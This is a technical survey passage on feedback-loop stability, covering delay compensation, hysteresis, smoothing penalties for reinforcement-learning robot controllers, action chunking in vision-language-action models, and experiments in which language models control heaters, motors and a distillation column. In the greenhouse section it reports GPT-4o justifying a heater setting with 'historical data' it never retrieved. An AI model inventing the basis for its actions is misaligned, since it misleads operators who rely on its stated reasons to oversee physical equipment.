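A cap limits every correction to *m*, however large the error. It contains the damage from a single bad reading or absurd output and stops swings from growing indefinitely, but it doesn't make an unstable loop settle. With a gain of 0.8 and a delay of two, the uncapped agent turned an error of 10 into one of −32 by decision 13. With a cap of 1, the error falls by one unit at a time, reaches zero at decision 10, and then keeps cycling between −1.8 and 1.8. The cap lowers the effective gain only for large errors, so the agent corrects small errors near the target as strongly as before.

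Caps also slow recovery, and they fail when the outside change is faster than the largest allowed step. GoldSim simulated a pond whose inflow rose steadily until it exceeded the outflow's capacity of 100 m³ a day, after which the volume kept rising. A capacity of 170 m³ a day would have been enough, but would have caused much more switching in the early days, when the inflow was low.

If the agent also accumulates past error, a cap can cause windup just as a fully open valve can. *PID Control* describes a rule that prevents windup by having the controller stop adding to the sum when its output is at the limit and the addition would push the output further past it. Freezing the sum whenever the output is at a limit is riskier, because the controller may get stuck at a non-zero error.

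### Counting corrections already under way

None of the remedies so far accounts for corrections that have not yet taken effect. An agent can do so by keeping a list of them. Let *c*(*t*) be the correction at decision *t*, with a minus sign if it lowers the quantity. The agent sees the error *x*(*t*−*d*) and calculates

*p*(*t*) = *x*(*t*−*d*) + *c*(*t*−1) + … + *c*(*t*−*d*)

It then corrects by *c*(*t*) = −*k*·*p*(*t*). At the next decision, the oldest correction on the list shows up in the reading, so the agent removes it from the list, and the sum stays the same. Only the new correction changes it:

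*p*(*t*+1) = *p*(*t*) + *c*(*t*) = (1 − *k*)·*p*(*t*)

The delay *d* no longer appears, so the limits are the same as for a loop without delay. The error dies out at any gain below 2, and it does so without swings at gains up to 1.

Counting also removes the extra noise that delay caused. At a gain of 0.8 and a delay of one, the variance of the true error falls from 2.57σ² to 0.67σ². Counting does not correct for drift during the delay, which adds *dq*σ² to the variance, where *q*σ² is again the variance of the drift per decision.

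In engineering, this idea is known as the Smith predictor, which Smith proposed in 1957. It uses a model of the process to predict the effects past actions have yet to produce, so it also works where those effects build up gradually. Åström and Hägglund explain in the chapter *Predictive Control* that it is equivalent to an ordinary controller that subtracts the effects of past actions from the error.

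All of this depends on knowing the delay. If the true delay is two decisions, the agent's assumption about it changes the gain limit drastically:

| Delay the agent assumes | Error dies out if *k* is below |
|---|---|
| 0 (no counting) | 0.618 |
| 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 (correct) | 2 |
| 3 | 0.667 |

An agent with a gain of 0.8 would settle within a few decisions if its estimate of the delay were right, and diverge if the estimate were off by one in either direction. A gain of 0.5 would be safe in all four cases. *Predictive Control* reports a similar result for the Smith predictor, which tolerates a smaller percentage error in the delay as the loop gets faster or the delay longer. In one example, with a delay twice the process's own response time, the loop became unstable when the real delay was 27% longer than the model's. In another, with a delay eight times the response time, it became unstable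 at 7%. Such accuracy is hard to achieve with an LLM whose computing time varies from call to call, unless the software records when each action took effect.

Even a perfect model can't anticipate an outside disturbance, so the quantity moves uncontrolled for the length of the delay. A constant disturbance can also leave a permanent error in a process where the effects of corrections last. If a draught cools a room by 0.1 °C per decision and the delay is two decisions, the room stays 0.2 °C too cold, even if the agent accumulates past error. This happens because the agent subtracts the 0.2 °C of pending corrections from the current error and gets zero.

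### Why hysteresis is both a cure and a fault

Engineers use "hysteresis" for both the thermostat's two thresholds and the slack in a worn valve because in both cases the response depends on the direction the input came from. The thermostat's gap is part of its decision rule, and the heater responds in full once the reading crosses a threshold. In a worn valve, the gap is between the command and the movement, so after every change of direction the controller's commands have no effect until they have taken up the slack.

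That slack acts as an extra delay. If it covers 10% of the valve's range and the agent changes its command by 2% per decision, the valve doesn't move for five decisions. The delay is longest near the target, where corrections are smaller and take more decisions to cross the slack. According to Power Magazine, a loop that controls an accumulating quantity such as a tank level will oscillate if its valve has this defect, and faster tuning is the wrong response because the aggressive settings still apply once the valve starts to move.

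Slack can also cause automatic tuning to set a controller's gain too high. Åström and Hägglund warn in *Loop and Performance Assessment* that this happens because the on-off tuning procedure underestimates how strongly a process with a slack valve responds. They test for slack with two steps in one direction followed by an equal step back. If the measurement doesn't return to the level it reached after the first step, the difference indicates how much slack there is.

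When an agent sticks to its last decision, the gap between its switching points is in its decision rule, as in a thermostat, but nobody chose the width. A tester can measure the gap by slowly raising and then slowly lowering the reading and recording where the agent switches in each direction. The same chapter describes this test for a valve, using its command instead of a reading. A gap of 1.8 °C would suit a sensor whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, but it would be wider than the noise requires if the sensor were ten times as precise.

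## Experiments on reinforcement-learning and robot controllers that jitter

The remedies in the previous section work from outside the agent. With RL, engineers can also try to train the agent to act steadily. Much of this work comes from robotics, where trained controllers often jitter, meaning that their motor commands change rapidly although the task doesn't require it. Jitter is chatter in an action that can take any value in a range, such as a torque. It wastes power, overheats motors and wears out parts. *Athena-WBC* (2026) tested humanoid controllers on 4,319 motion clips. On 4,309 of them, a controller trained without smoothness terms put more energy into rapid action changes than a reference controller did.

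### Why training produces jitter

Many reward functions depend only on the result, so they don't penalise large or sudden actions. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses optimal control theory to derive the best policy for such rewards. Suppose an action *a* can take any value from −1 to 1 and affects the system in proportion to that value. Let *b* be the long-run benefit of one more unit of action at a given moment. The best action maximises *b*·*a* minus any penalty for acting.

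| Cost of acting | Best action |
|---|---|
| None | 1 if *b* > 0, −1 if *b* < 0 |
| \|*a*\| | 0 if *b* is between −1 and 1, otherwise 1 or −1 |
| *a*² | *b*/2, up to the limits of 1 and −1 |

If *b* falls from 0.01 to −0.01, an agent with no penalty on its actions switches from full forward to full reverse. With the squared penalty, its action moves only from 0.005 to −0.005. Near a target, *b* is often close to zero, so a small sensor error can flip its sign.

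Seyde and colleagues then trained agents that could choose only the two extremes. Across four RL algorithms, these agents scored about as well on most simulated tasks as agents with the full range of actions, which often chose the extremes anyway. They also handled noisy, delayed and missing readings about equally well. This may be because a robot's body has too much mass to follow the jumps, and so smooths them out. Training in a simulator that ignores heat and wear therefore does little to discourage jitter.

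Penalizing actions can hinder training. In tasks where rewards were rare, agents that could use the full range of actions avoided the penalty by barely moving, so they never found the reward. On a simulated four-legged runner, penalizing large actions and changes between actions made the motion smoother but lowered the score on the original reward.

Jitter also appears in very simple tasks. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a task with no noise or delay, where the agent observes an error and its action is added to the current state. The best policy outputs an action equal to the error, a gain of 1. The trained agents learned a policy close to an on-off switch and oscillated around the target. Large steps probably helped them reach distant targets early in training, and the agents seemed unable to unlearn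 this behavior later.

Jitter can also arise when a neural network maps two nearly equal observations to very different actions. The network's gain is high there, so sensor noise makes the actions jump even if the robot is standing still. In many RL methods, the critic, a second network that estimates the long-run reward of each action, may contribute to the problem. The policy learns by moving towards actions with higher estimates, so, according to *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026), the shape of the critic's estimates determines how stable the policy is.

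### CAPS and the drone experiment

Mysore and colleagues proposed a remedy called CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which is still a standard comparison in 2026. During training, it subtracts two penalties from the objective *J* that the algorithm would otherwise maximise:

*J* − *λ*ₜ·‖π(*s*ₜ) − π(*s*ₜ₊₁)‖ − *λ*ₛ·‖π(*s*ₜ) − π(*s*ₜ + noise)‖

Here π(*s*ₜ) is the policy's action in state *s*ₜ, and the weights *λ*ₜ and *λ*ₛ set the strength of the penalties. The first, temporal penalty grows with the difference between successive actions. The second, spatial penalty grows with the difference between the action in a state and the action in a randomly shifted copy of that state, and the designer matches the shift to the expected sensor noise. Both penalties act directly on the policy network, whereas a penalty in the reward, such as the one on valve movements in the hotel controller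 of Ali and colleagues, affects the policy only through the algorithm's estimate of future reward.

To measure jitter, the paper breaks the record of actions into frequencies and calculates

*Sm* = (2/(*n*·*f*ₛ)) · Σ *M*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

where *M*ᵢ is the amplitude at frequency *f*ᵢ, *n* is the number of frequencies and *f*ₛ is the sampling rate. A fast swing therefore counts for more than a slow swing of the same size, and lower scores are smoother. Scores are comparable only within the same task.

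CAPS improved the average smoothness score in all 16 combinations of four simulated tasks and four algorithms. The average reward fell in nine combinations and rose in seven, including all four on Ant, a four-legged walker. For example, with the TD3 algorithm on a pendulum task, CAPS cut the smoothness score by 87% (lower is smoother), while the reward fell from −153 to −173.

The best-known result comes from a real quadrotor drone that had to follow a pilot's commanded rotation rates. The table gives the test-flight results.

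| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score (×1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both penalties) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The paper's "almost 80% reduction in power consumption" is the drop in current from 22.87 amps with Neuroflight to 4.86 amps with CAPS. Neuroflight was an earlier learned controller whose designers had tried to get smooth control through an elaborate reward. The CAPS agents also had a simpler reward, so the penalties may not account for the whole drop. CAPS drew 40% less current than the conventional controller but had almost twice the tracking error. The conventional controller could probably have performed better, since its gains were set with the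 Ziegler-Nichols method.

CAPS was also more reliable to train. All ten agents trained with it could fly, whereas most Neuroflight agents failed on the real drone, so the table shows only the best Neuroflight agent. Smoothing the output of an already trained network could not replace CAPS in the simple tracking task, where one type of filter made a well-trained agent lose control completely.

### Newer penalties

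The spatial penalty in CAPS compares real states with artificial ones that the robot might never encounter. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) count two states as similar if both could follow from the same previous state. Their method, ASAP, gives the policy network a second output that predicts the next action from the previous state. Training pulls the actual action towards this prediction, which approximates the average action over all the states that could have come next.

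ASAP also uses a temporal penalty from Grad-CAPS, a 2024 method. The penalty depends on *a*ₜ₊₁ − 2*a*ₜ + *a*ₜ₋₁, which measures how much the change in action differs from one step to the next. A motor command that rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 is not penalized, but one that goes from 0.1 to 0.3 and back to 0.1 is.

With the RL algorithm PPO, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43% across six simulated tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, ASAP lowered the score by 90%, but the average return (the total reward per episode) also fell, from 2,902 to 2,691. Kwak and Hwang suspect that the method smoothed too much where the robot had to change its action quickly. However, individual results varied by about 1,000 points, so the drop in return could be due to chance. On a simulated Franka arm that had to reach a target, the score fell by 31% and the average position error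 fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm.

L2C2, a 2022 method, also treats different parts of the state space differently. It penalises differences between the action in a state and the actions in a region whose size depends on how far the state moved in one step. Kwak and Hwang found that it barely reduced jitter. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) traced this to three flaws in the implementation in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*.

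L2C2 was meant to give the most weight to samples close to the original state, but it measured distance by the largest shift in any one variable. With 30 variables, that shift averages 97% of the maximum possible shift, so nearly every sample got close to the minimum weight, which is a hundredth of the maximum weight. The penalty also levelled off when two actions were very different, so training had little effect where the jitter was worst. Averaging over all samples also diluted the influence of the few states with extreme jumps.

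The redesigned version rescales the distances, uses an unbounded measure of difference and prioritizes the worst cases. In tests on three tasks with two algorithms and 20 training runs each, it made actions smoother in all six combinations and improved task performance in all but one, Hopper with one of the algorithms. Fixing only one flaw in the original did not significantly improve results. On Ant, where the goal is to move as fast as possible, stronger smoothing lowered the return.

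### Is the temporal penalty enough?

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present CATS, a method that drops the spatial penalty and keeps only a temporal one, raising its weight steadily from zero during training. Such an agent might remain sensitive to sensor noise, because the penalty compares only consecutive states.

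Their proof shows why this need not happen. Suppose two states can both lead to the same next state. The penalty pulls the action in each of them towards the action in that next state, and so pulls them towards each other. Let *L*ₜ be the average squared difference between an action and the next one, and *L*ₛ the average squared difference between the actions in two randomly drawn states that share a next state. Then

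*L*ₛ ≤ 2*L*ₜ

For example, suppose two equally likely states have actions of 0.4 and 0.6, and both lead to a state with an action of 0.5. Each action differs from the next by 0.1, so *L*ₜ is 0.01. Two random draws give different states half the time, and the actions in those states differ by 0.2, so *L*ₛ is 0.02, exactly the limit. If the next action were 0.7, *L*ₛ would stay at 0.02 and the limit would rise to 0.10.

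The proof covers only states that share a next state. Its result extends to sensor noise if nearby states usually share one, which Ahn and colleagues assume and then test. On most tasks, CATS was about as insensitive to noise as several methods with a spatial penalty. CATS reduced the smoothness score by an average of 63% across five tasks with the PPO and SAC algorithms. On the three walking and hopping tasks, it was the only method tested that never lowered the average return.

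This comparison somewhat favours CATS because Ahn and colleagues tuned it for these tests, choosing the smoothest setting that preserved the return, but ran CAPS, L2C2 and ASAP with settings from the ASAP paper. A fairer test compared methods at equal smoothness. The temporal and spatial penalties from CAPS gave similar returns with moderate smoothing, but the temporal penalty preserved much more of the return with strong smoothing.

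Kwak and Hwang reached a different conclusion. When they added their spatial penalty to the temporal penalty from CAPS, the smoothness score fell by a further 37% on Hopper and 55% on Walker, a two-legged robot, with slightly higher returns. But adding any penalty increases total smoothing, so a stronger temporal penalty might have done the same. The equal-smoothness test, meanwhile, didn't include ASAP's spatial penalty. The two papers come from the same university and share two authors. Together, they don't settle whether a well-designed spatial penalty is worth having.

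They also disagree with the L2C2 redesign about lost reward on Ant, and the timing of the penalty may explain part of the disagreement. With SAC, Ahn and colleagues measured a return of 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start, and 4,251 when the penalty rose gradually to the same level. The gradual increase let the agent learn to walk before learning to walk smoothly, although it ended up less smooth than with the full penalty throughout.

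### A smooth action does not prove a stable loop

The smoothness score is designed to detect rapid changes, so it can miss the slower swings that delay causes. In the one-line model, a loop with a delay of three decisions swings with a period of 14 decisions at its stability limit. This swing scores only a seventh as high as an equally large one that reverses at every decision. An agent stuck on one action gets a perfect score of zero.

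For this reason, researchers usually report the return as well. *DAMPER* (2026), a more recent smoothing method, uses the same two measures. The return shows whether a robot falls over, but only under the simulated conditions. For example, the CATS tests varied the sensor noise but not the delay, so they don't show how much delay the smoother policies could tolerate.

The CATS paper's experiment on a real Franka arm illustrates the difference between smooth motion and good control. Ahn and colleagues trained the policies in simulation, then had the arm move to 36 targets and stay near each for a second.

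| Training | Smoothness score | Stayed within 5 cm | Stayed within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 6.104 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| CAPS | 0.081 | 0% | 50.0% |
| CATS | 0.105 | 16.7% | 72.2% |

Without a penalty, the arm swung too much to stay near its target. CAPS gave the smoothest actions but never met the 5 cm requirement on the real arm, although it had met it 99.9% of the time in simulation. The penalties removed most of the jitter and helped the arm stay within 10 cm of its target, but did not make it accurate.

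A smoothing penalty in effect lowers the policy's gain, and a legged robot that corrects too weakly falls over. The agents of Seyde and colleagues walked and balanced well in simulation using only extreme actions, so jitter doesn't prove that a controller is unstable.

Testing a loop's stability requires disturbing it. Kobayashi and Yamanaka disturbed a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot by commanding abrupt changes of direction without pauses and doubling the sideways speed. The robot fell with the ordinary policy but kept its balance with the redesigned L2C2. This is more direct evidence of a steadier loop than any smoothness score, but it comes from a video demonstration. In their measured comparison, which used ten trials with gentler commands, walking was smoother and more efficient, with similar tracking accuracy.

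### Jumps where action sequences meet

Robots that run large models can jitter for a different reason. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, but it is too slow to compute every action separately. It therefore outputs a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. In the experiments in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), each chunk contained 50 actions, enough for one second of movement, and computing and sending the next chunk took about a tenth of a second.

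A robot that waits for each new sequence of actions keeps stopping and starting. If it keeps moving while the model computes, the new sequence is based on an old observation and may not fit its current motion. Suppose the old sequence takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. Both plans may be valid, as *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out, but switching between them halfway causes a violent jump. When the robot is touching something, even smaller jumps can shift the point of contact and make the task fail, according to *Action ControlNet* (2026).

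Averaging the overlapping sequences can fail as a remedy because the average of a path over an obstacle and a path under it may run into the obstacle. On a real two-armed robot, averaging caused oscillations strong enough to trigger its protective stop whenever Black and colleagues added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. Averaging also includes plans based on older observations, which adds lag, as a filter does. The experiment did not separate these two causes.

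Their own method, real-time chunking, makes the model complete the old sequence instead of starting afresh:

1. The software estimates how many actions the robot will execute before the new sequence is ready, and fixes those at their old values.
2. The model generates the rest of the sequence so that it continues smoothly from the fixed part.
3. Where the old sequence still overlaps with the new one, the model stays close to it at first and then departs from it more and more freely.

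Black and colleagues ran 480 trials on six tasks, such as lighting a candle and plugging in a network cable, to compare four methods at three levels of delay. With real-time chunking, the robot was as fast and successful with 200 milliseconds of added delay as with none. A robot that paused between action sequences became steadily less productive as the delay grew.

Later tests were less favourable. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared several remedies on 40 simulated manipulation tasks, using a smaller model. The table gives approximate success rates.

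| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switch as soon as the new sequence is ready | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Model trained to continue a fixed part, with delays of up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| Small extra network corrects every action | 70% | 58% |

The simulated robot executed up to 50 actions from each 50-action sequence. Real-time chunking is meant for shorter runs, which leave part of the old sequence to overlap with the new one. The long runs may partly explain the method's poor result, but Agouzoul also found that it hardly helped at long delays in a second simulator.

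The method that performed best uses the latest observation to correct every action. This suggests that the jump between sequences is only part of the problem, because a sequence that joins the previous one perfectly can still be out of date. The frequent corrections raised the computation per sequence by 75% in the manipulation tests.

Fixing part of the old plan also introduces hysteresis. It prevents the robot from switching back and forth between two routes around an obstacle, but it could make the robot stick with one after the obstacle has moved. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) raises this concern about models trained to continue a fixed part, which may favour the previous path. *React When You Need To* (2026) criticises existing methods for usually computing new sequences continuously or at a fixed rate, whether or not anything has changed. Its own method computes them in response to events, like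 a controller with a deadband.

Other researchers try to remove the mismatch during training. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ChunkFlow*, argue that blending two sequences only reweights conflicting predictions. They train the model with penalties for mismatches where sequences meet and for abrupt changes in action, and report a better balance of success and stability in simulation and on real robots.

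*Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) measures the jumps in two ways, by the difference between overlapping sequences and by the gap where they meet. It calculates both from recorded demonstrations, so the test is open-loop, like the hotel controller's shadow running. The test can show a jump, but not whether the robot would recover from it.

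## Experiments with language models controlling physical processes

Outside robotics, researchers have tested language models mostly on slow processes such as ovens, greenhouses and distillation columns, where one decision every minute or five minutes can be enough. The model may set the heater directly, adjust the gains of a coded controller, or set that controller's target.

### The LLM as a source of delay and error

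Du and Chan use concepts that engineers already apply to controllers connected by unreliable networks to describe an LLM in a feedback loop. The tokens in the third row are the pieces of text that an LLM produces one at a time.

| What happens | Engineering equivalent | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes time to compute | Delay | Its choice rests on old readings |
| A call fails or times out | Lost signal | The previous choice stays in force |
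| The model writes its numbers as tokens | Rounding | Only certain values are available |
| The model gives a plausible but wrong answer | Disturbance | The process gets a push it didn't need |

They write the model's choice as *θ* = *θ*\* + *δ*, where *θ*\* is the ideal choice and *δ* is the model's error. Their stability template requires that the coded inner loop respond to any bounded disturbance with a bounded deviation, and that the model's error be bounded. If both hold, the process stays within some distance of where it should be, and this distance grows with the size of the model's errors and the time between calls.

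Suppose an LLM chooses a thermostat's setpoint every two hours. If each choice is at most 0.5 °C off and the ideal setpoint drifts by at most 0.2 °C an hour, the setpoint is never more than 0.9 °C off. A working thermostat then keeps the room within about 0.9 °C of the ideal temperature.

Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because the conditions have to be established separately for each application. The condition on the model is harder to establish, since their bound holds only with a certain probability and they allow for rare errors that are very large. If a bound holds for 99% of calls, a model that decides every five minutes exceeds it about three times a day. Even a loop that meets both conditions may oscillate indefinitely, because a bounded deviation can be a limit cycle.

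The template says little about agents that change the controller itself. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu extend the dwell-time condition to agents that also retune gains and take time to think. The average time *τ* between switches must satisfy

*τ* > ln *ν* / (*γ* − *Lρ* − *βD*)

As before, *ν* measures how much harm a switch can do, and *γ* measures how fast the error decays. The agent retunes at a speed of at most *ρ*, and its delays add up to at most *D*. *L* and *β* measure how much the retuning and the delays, respectively, slow the decay.

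In the earlier example, with *ν* = 2 and *γ* = 0.1 per minute, the agent had to wait an average of 6.9 minutes between switches. If retuning reduces the decay rate by 0.05 per minute, the required wait doubles to 13.9 minutes. If delay reduces the rate by another 0.025, the wait doubles again. If the two together reduce the rate to zero, the theorem can't guarantee stability at any switching rate, although a particular loop might still be stable. If one agent retunes and another switches, neither can check the condition alone.

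Eslami and Yu asked a small model, gemma3:1b, for a rule for switching between two controllers, each stable on its own. The model returned a single threshold of 0.55 without hysteresis, and the simulated loop chattered around it. The simulation did not include the LLM, so it shows the effect of a bad rule rather than the behaviour of an LLM inside a loop. As printed in the paper, both control laws would steer the system to zero, well away from the threshold, so the chatter probably depends on the target of 1 that one controller was supposed to track.

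### Following a switching rule in plain English

Researchers have also given an LLM a sound switching rule instead of having it invent one. The LLM controlled a simulated oven with a target of 150 °C, using a thermostat's two-threshold rule with thresholds of 140 and 160 °C. The prompt stated the rule in plain English and included the instruction to hold the last action when the temperature was between the thresholds.

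A language model ran on a desktop computer. At each step, the software gave it the last available temperature and the previous action, and it had to answer with a single token, 0 or 1. If the answer was invalid, the software retried a few times. If the retries also failed, a coded version of the rule chose the action.

The model and a coded relay with the same on-off rule made identical decisions throughout the main run, and each switched the heater 20 times. With noise added to the sensor, the model switched it 21 times. The researchers then replaced the rule in the prompt with a single threshold at 150 °C and removed the instruction to hold the last action. The model switched the heater 58 times, but the temperature was between 140 and 160 °C for 92% of the time, up from 70%.

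The two-threshold rule kept the oven in the band for less time because it switches only at the band's edges, and each decision took effect one step late. A designer who needs the oven to stay between 140 and 160 °C would have to set the thresholds further inside that range.

The experiment tested whether the model could follow a stated rule. The extra switches came from the single threshold, and a coded relay with the same threshold would have chattered too. The software supplied the memory that hysteresis requires by putting the previous action in every prompt. It also always took the model's most probable token, which suppresses run-to-run variance. The results therefore support using an LLM to carry out a written rule on a slow process, but they don't show whether the model would have chosen hysteresis for itself.

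### Control without a stated rule

In the greenhouse experiment in *Large Language Models for Control*, GPT-4o controlled a fan and a 100-watt heater in a real acrylic box, 60 cm high, that held a live plant. The basic prompt gave the temperatures and asked for heater and fan settings that would maintain the target. It included no thresholds, gain or record of the previous action.

The researchers tested the model alone, with a database of earlier runs, and with prediction models that let it try settings before choosing one. All versions followed the changing target. On its own, the model used only a few heater levels and the temperature was fairly smooth. With the database, it mostly ran the heater close to fully on or fully off. With a prediction model, it used many more levels, and some of these versions still oscillated near the target.

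The extra tools thus changed how the LLM controlled the process but didn't reliably reduce the error. It is harder to judge how serious the oscillation was, because the paper plots it but doesn't report the number of swings. The paper also compares the LLM versions only with each other, so it can't show whether a thermostat would have done better.

In one logged decision, the language model misread a predictor's output when choosing a heater setting. The greenhouse was at 27 °C and the target was 30 °C. The predictor gave 30.08 °C for full heat and 28.93 °C for 80% heat. The model chose 80% heat, even though that prediction was more than a degree below the target. Its stated reasons were that 80% came closest to the target and that full heat could overshoot.

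In another case, the temperature was 28.4 °C and the target was 31 °C. The model was supposed to consult the database but stopped before fetching any temperature readings. It set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan, which cools the greenhouse, and justified this with "historical data" it had never retrieved. The setting resembled ones it had used shortly before.

In Du and Chan's scheme, a failure like this would be a lost signal. Here the software accepted the reply anyway, so the failure led to a wrong answer. The researchers recommend checking that the data have arrived before acting on the model's choice.

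When the prompt made low fan use the first priority, every version used the fan less. The versions with prediction models then tracked falling targets less accurately, because the fan was their main means of cooling. An operator can therefore change the controller's behaviour with one sentence, but would have to retest the loop.

Newer designs give the model more information. In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026), an LLM sets seven dampers, valves and fans in a building every five minutes. Its prompt includes the previous action and the latest change in each zone's temperature and carbon dioxide level, so the model can in principle make smaller corrections while an error is shrinking. The software also limits commands to the permitted range, though the paper notes that this does not guarantee stability.

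### Computing while the process keeps moving

The two-heater experiment in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* involved holding the heaters' average temperature at a setpoint while a fan cooled one of them. The conventional baseline was a PID controller, which responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, with a separate gain for each.

| Controller | Mean error, real heaters (°C) | Mean error, simulated heaters (°C) |
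|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | 1.29 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | not tested | 1.88 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | not tested | 2.12 |

GPT-3.5's error was 35% larger than PID's on the real heaters and about three times as large in the simulation, although the paper's abstract describes their performance as similar. Computing time doesn't explain the gap in the simulation, because the simulated heaters were paused while the model ran.

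Decisions took an average of 34 seconds on the real heaters, ranging from 11 to 73 seconds, compared with an average of 12 seconds in the simulation. The difference arose because the software checked each proposal and asked for a revision if the proposal would not bring the temperature closer to the setpoint. Meanwhile, the heaters kept running on the old command. New readings then conflicted with the model's predictions, which led to more revisions and more delay. Such an agent tends to slow down when the process is changing quickly, which is when delay does the most harm.

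The models also made errors in physics. In one example, an LLM predicted that a heater would warm by 3.7 °C over 27 seconds, while the reference equations gave 0.5 °C. A controller that overestimates the effect of heat sevenfold will apply too little heat, which lowers its effective gain and makes it more likely to be sluggish than to oscillate. In other examples, the model ignored heat losses or gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter.

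GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models by late 2026. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a better model alone does not solve the timing problem.

### Tuning a coded controller

An LLM can adjust only the gains while code makes the fast decisions. *When control meets large language models* (2026) distinguishes offline tuning, in which the model proposes gains from a description of the process, from tuning in the loop. Tuning in the loop adds a slow feedback loop around the fast one. The software measures how the process responds, the LLM proposes new gains, and the cycle repeats.

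In *Agentic AI For Real-Time Adaptive PID Control of Servo Motor*, Arif and Rahim (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini change the gains of a running PID loop that controlled a real motor. The motor had to turn back and forth between two angles, and the loop ran in code 500 times a second. One version of the prompt contained a nine-step tuning procedure, while the other mainly gave safe ranges for the gains and left the method to the model.

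| Run | Final proportional gain with the procedure | Final proportional gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3375 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.2375 | 0.35 |

Even with the procedure, the highest final gain was 2.7 times the lowest. In the one-line model with a delay of one, the loop settles at a gain of 0.4 but diverges at 1.08, which is 2.7 times as high. The motor's stability limit may have been far above all of these gains, but the spread shows how much the result depends on the run. Arif and Rahim conclude that the procedure made tuning more conservative. That fits run 3 better than run 1, where the two proportional gains were almost equal.

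The model also didn't carry out the procedure reliably. It was supposed to continue until the remaining error was below 0.03 radians, but in run 3 it stopped at about 0.21 radians (12 degrees), after reaching 0.05 earlier in the run. Without the procedure, about one run in ten ended with no final gains. In one of these, the motor overshot by 31% and then by 24%, and the model reasonably gave up because further increases might have made the loop unstable.

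Tuning reduced the average error in both versions, but it started from an arbitrary low gain that was easy to improve on. The experiment didn't include a standard tuning method, such as the on-off test described earlier, so it doesn't show whether the LLM was worth using.

The information a model gets about each response affects its chances of finding good gains. A sluggish loop and an oscillating one can have the same average error, so *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) also reports the overshoot, the number of setpoint crossings, the period of the oscillation and how quickly its peaks shrink. The software in *AgenticControl* (2025) counts crossings too. A single iteration may bring only a small improvement. In the *AgenticControl* log for a simple motor controller, one iteration reduced overshoot from 18.2% to 17.7%, with a target of 10%, and settling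 time from 4.78 to 4.22 seconds, with a target of 3.

*Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (2026) gives a model up to three attempts to design a controller, with feedback after each one. In one version of the test, the model must use all three, and only the best successful design counts. This is a fair way to assess a design tool. Repeated attempts are harmless in a simulator, but on a running process the two discarded designs would also have moved the equipment.

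### Choosing targets for a distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports the most detailed test with a 2026 model. A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. In the simulated column, the product at the top should contain 99% of the lighter liquid and the product at the bottom only 1%. Every five minutes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash set targets for both products. A coded controller then tried to meet them, using a linear model of the column to plan ahead.

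Rosenthal compared this with the same kind of controller without the LLM. The table gives the accumulated purity error at the 95th percentile, so it reflects poor runs rather than typical ones.

| Task | Coded controller alone | With the LLM choosing targets |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the specification from unusual conditions | 162.08 | 58.55 |
| Hold the specification after a change in the feed | 0.38 | 3.90 |

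The coded controller's linear model is inaccurate far from normal conditions, and Rosenthal attributes the LLM's advantage there to its ability to choose new targets. The comparison didn't include a coded rule that moved the targets, such as a gradual ramp, which might have achieved some of the same benefit. When the column was already at its specification, the existing target was correct, so any change the LLM made to it acted as a disturbance.

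In the worst failures, the LLM adopted the column's current composition as the new target. The coded controller then had almost no error to correct, so the column drifted further, and the LLM adopted the new composition as the target again. At one operating point, the column drifted far from its specification in 6 of 10 runs after the feed increased by 20%. A one-line clarification in the prompt reduced that number to zero. A test that looks only for oscillation would miss this kind of drift because it involves no repeated reversals.

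Rosenthal also tested a safety gate, software that simulates the next 30 minutes under each proposed target. If the simulation breaks any of nine limits, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last target it accepted. At the operating point with the drift, the gate cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77. But the early steps of the drift passed the check, so the last accepted target was already wrong by the time the gate intervened. In one logged case, the gate then rejected the LLM's attempt to return to the specification, which kept the process stuck at the wrong target.

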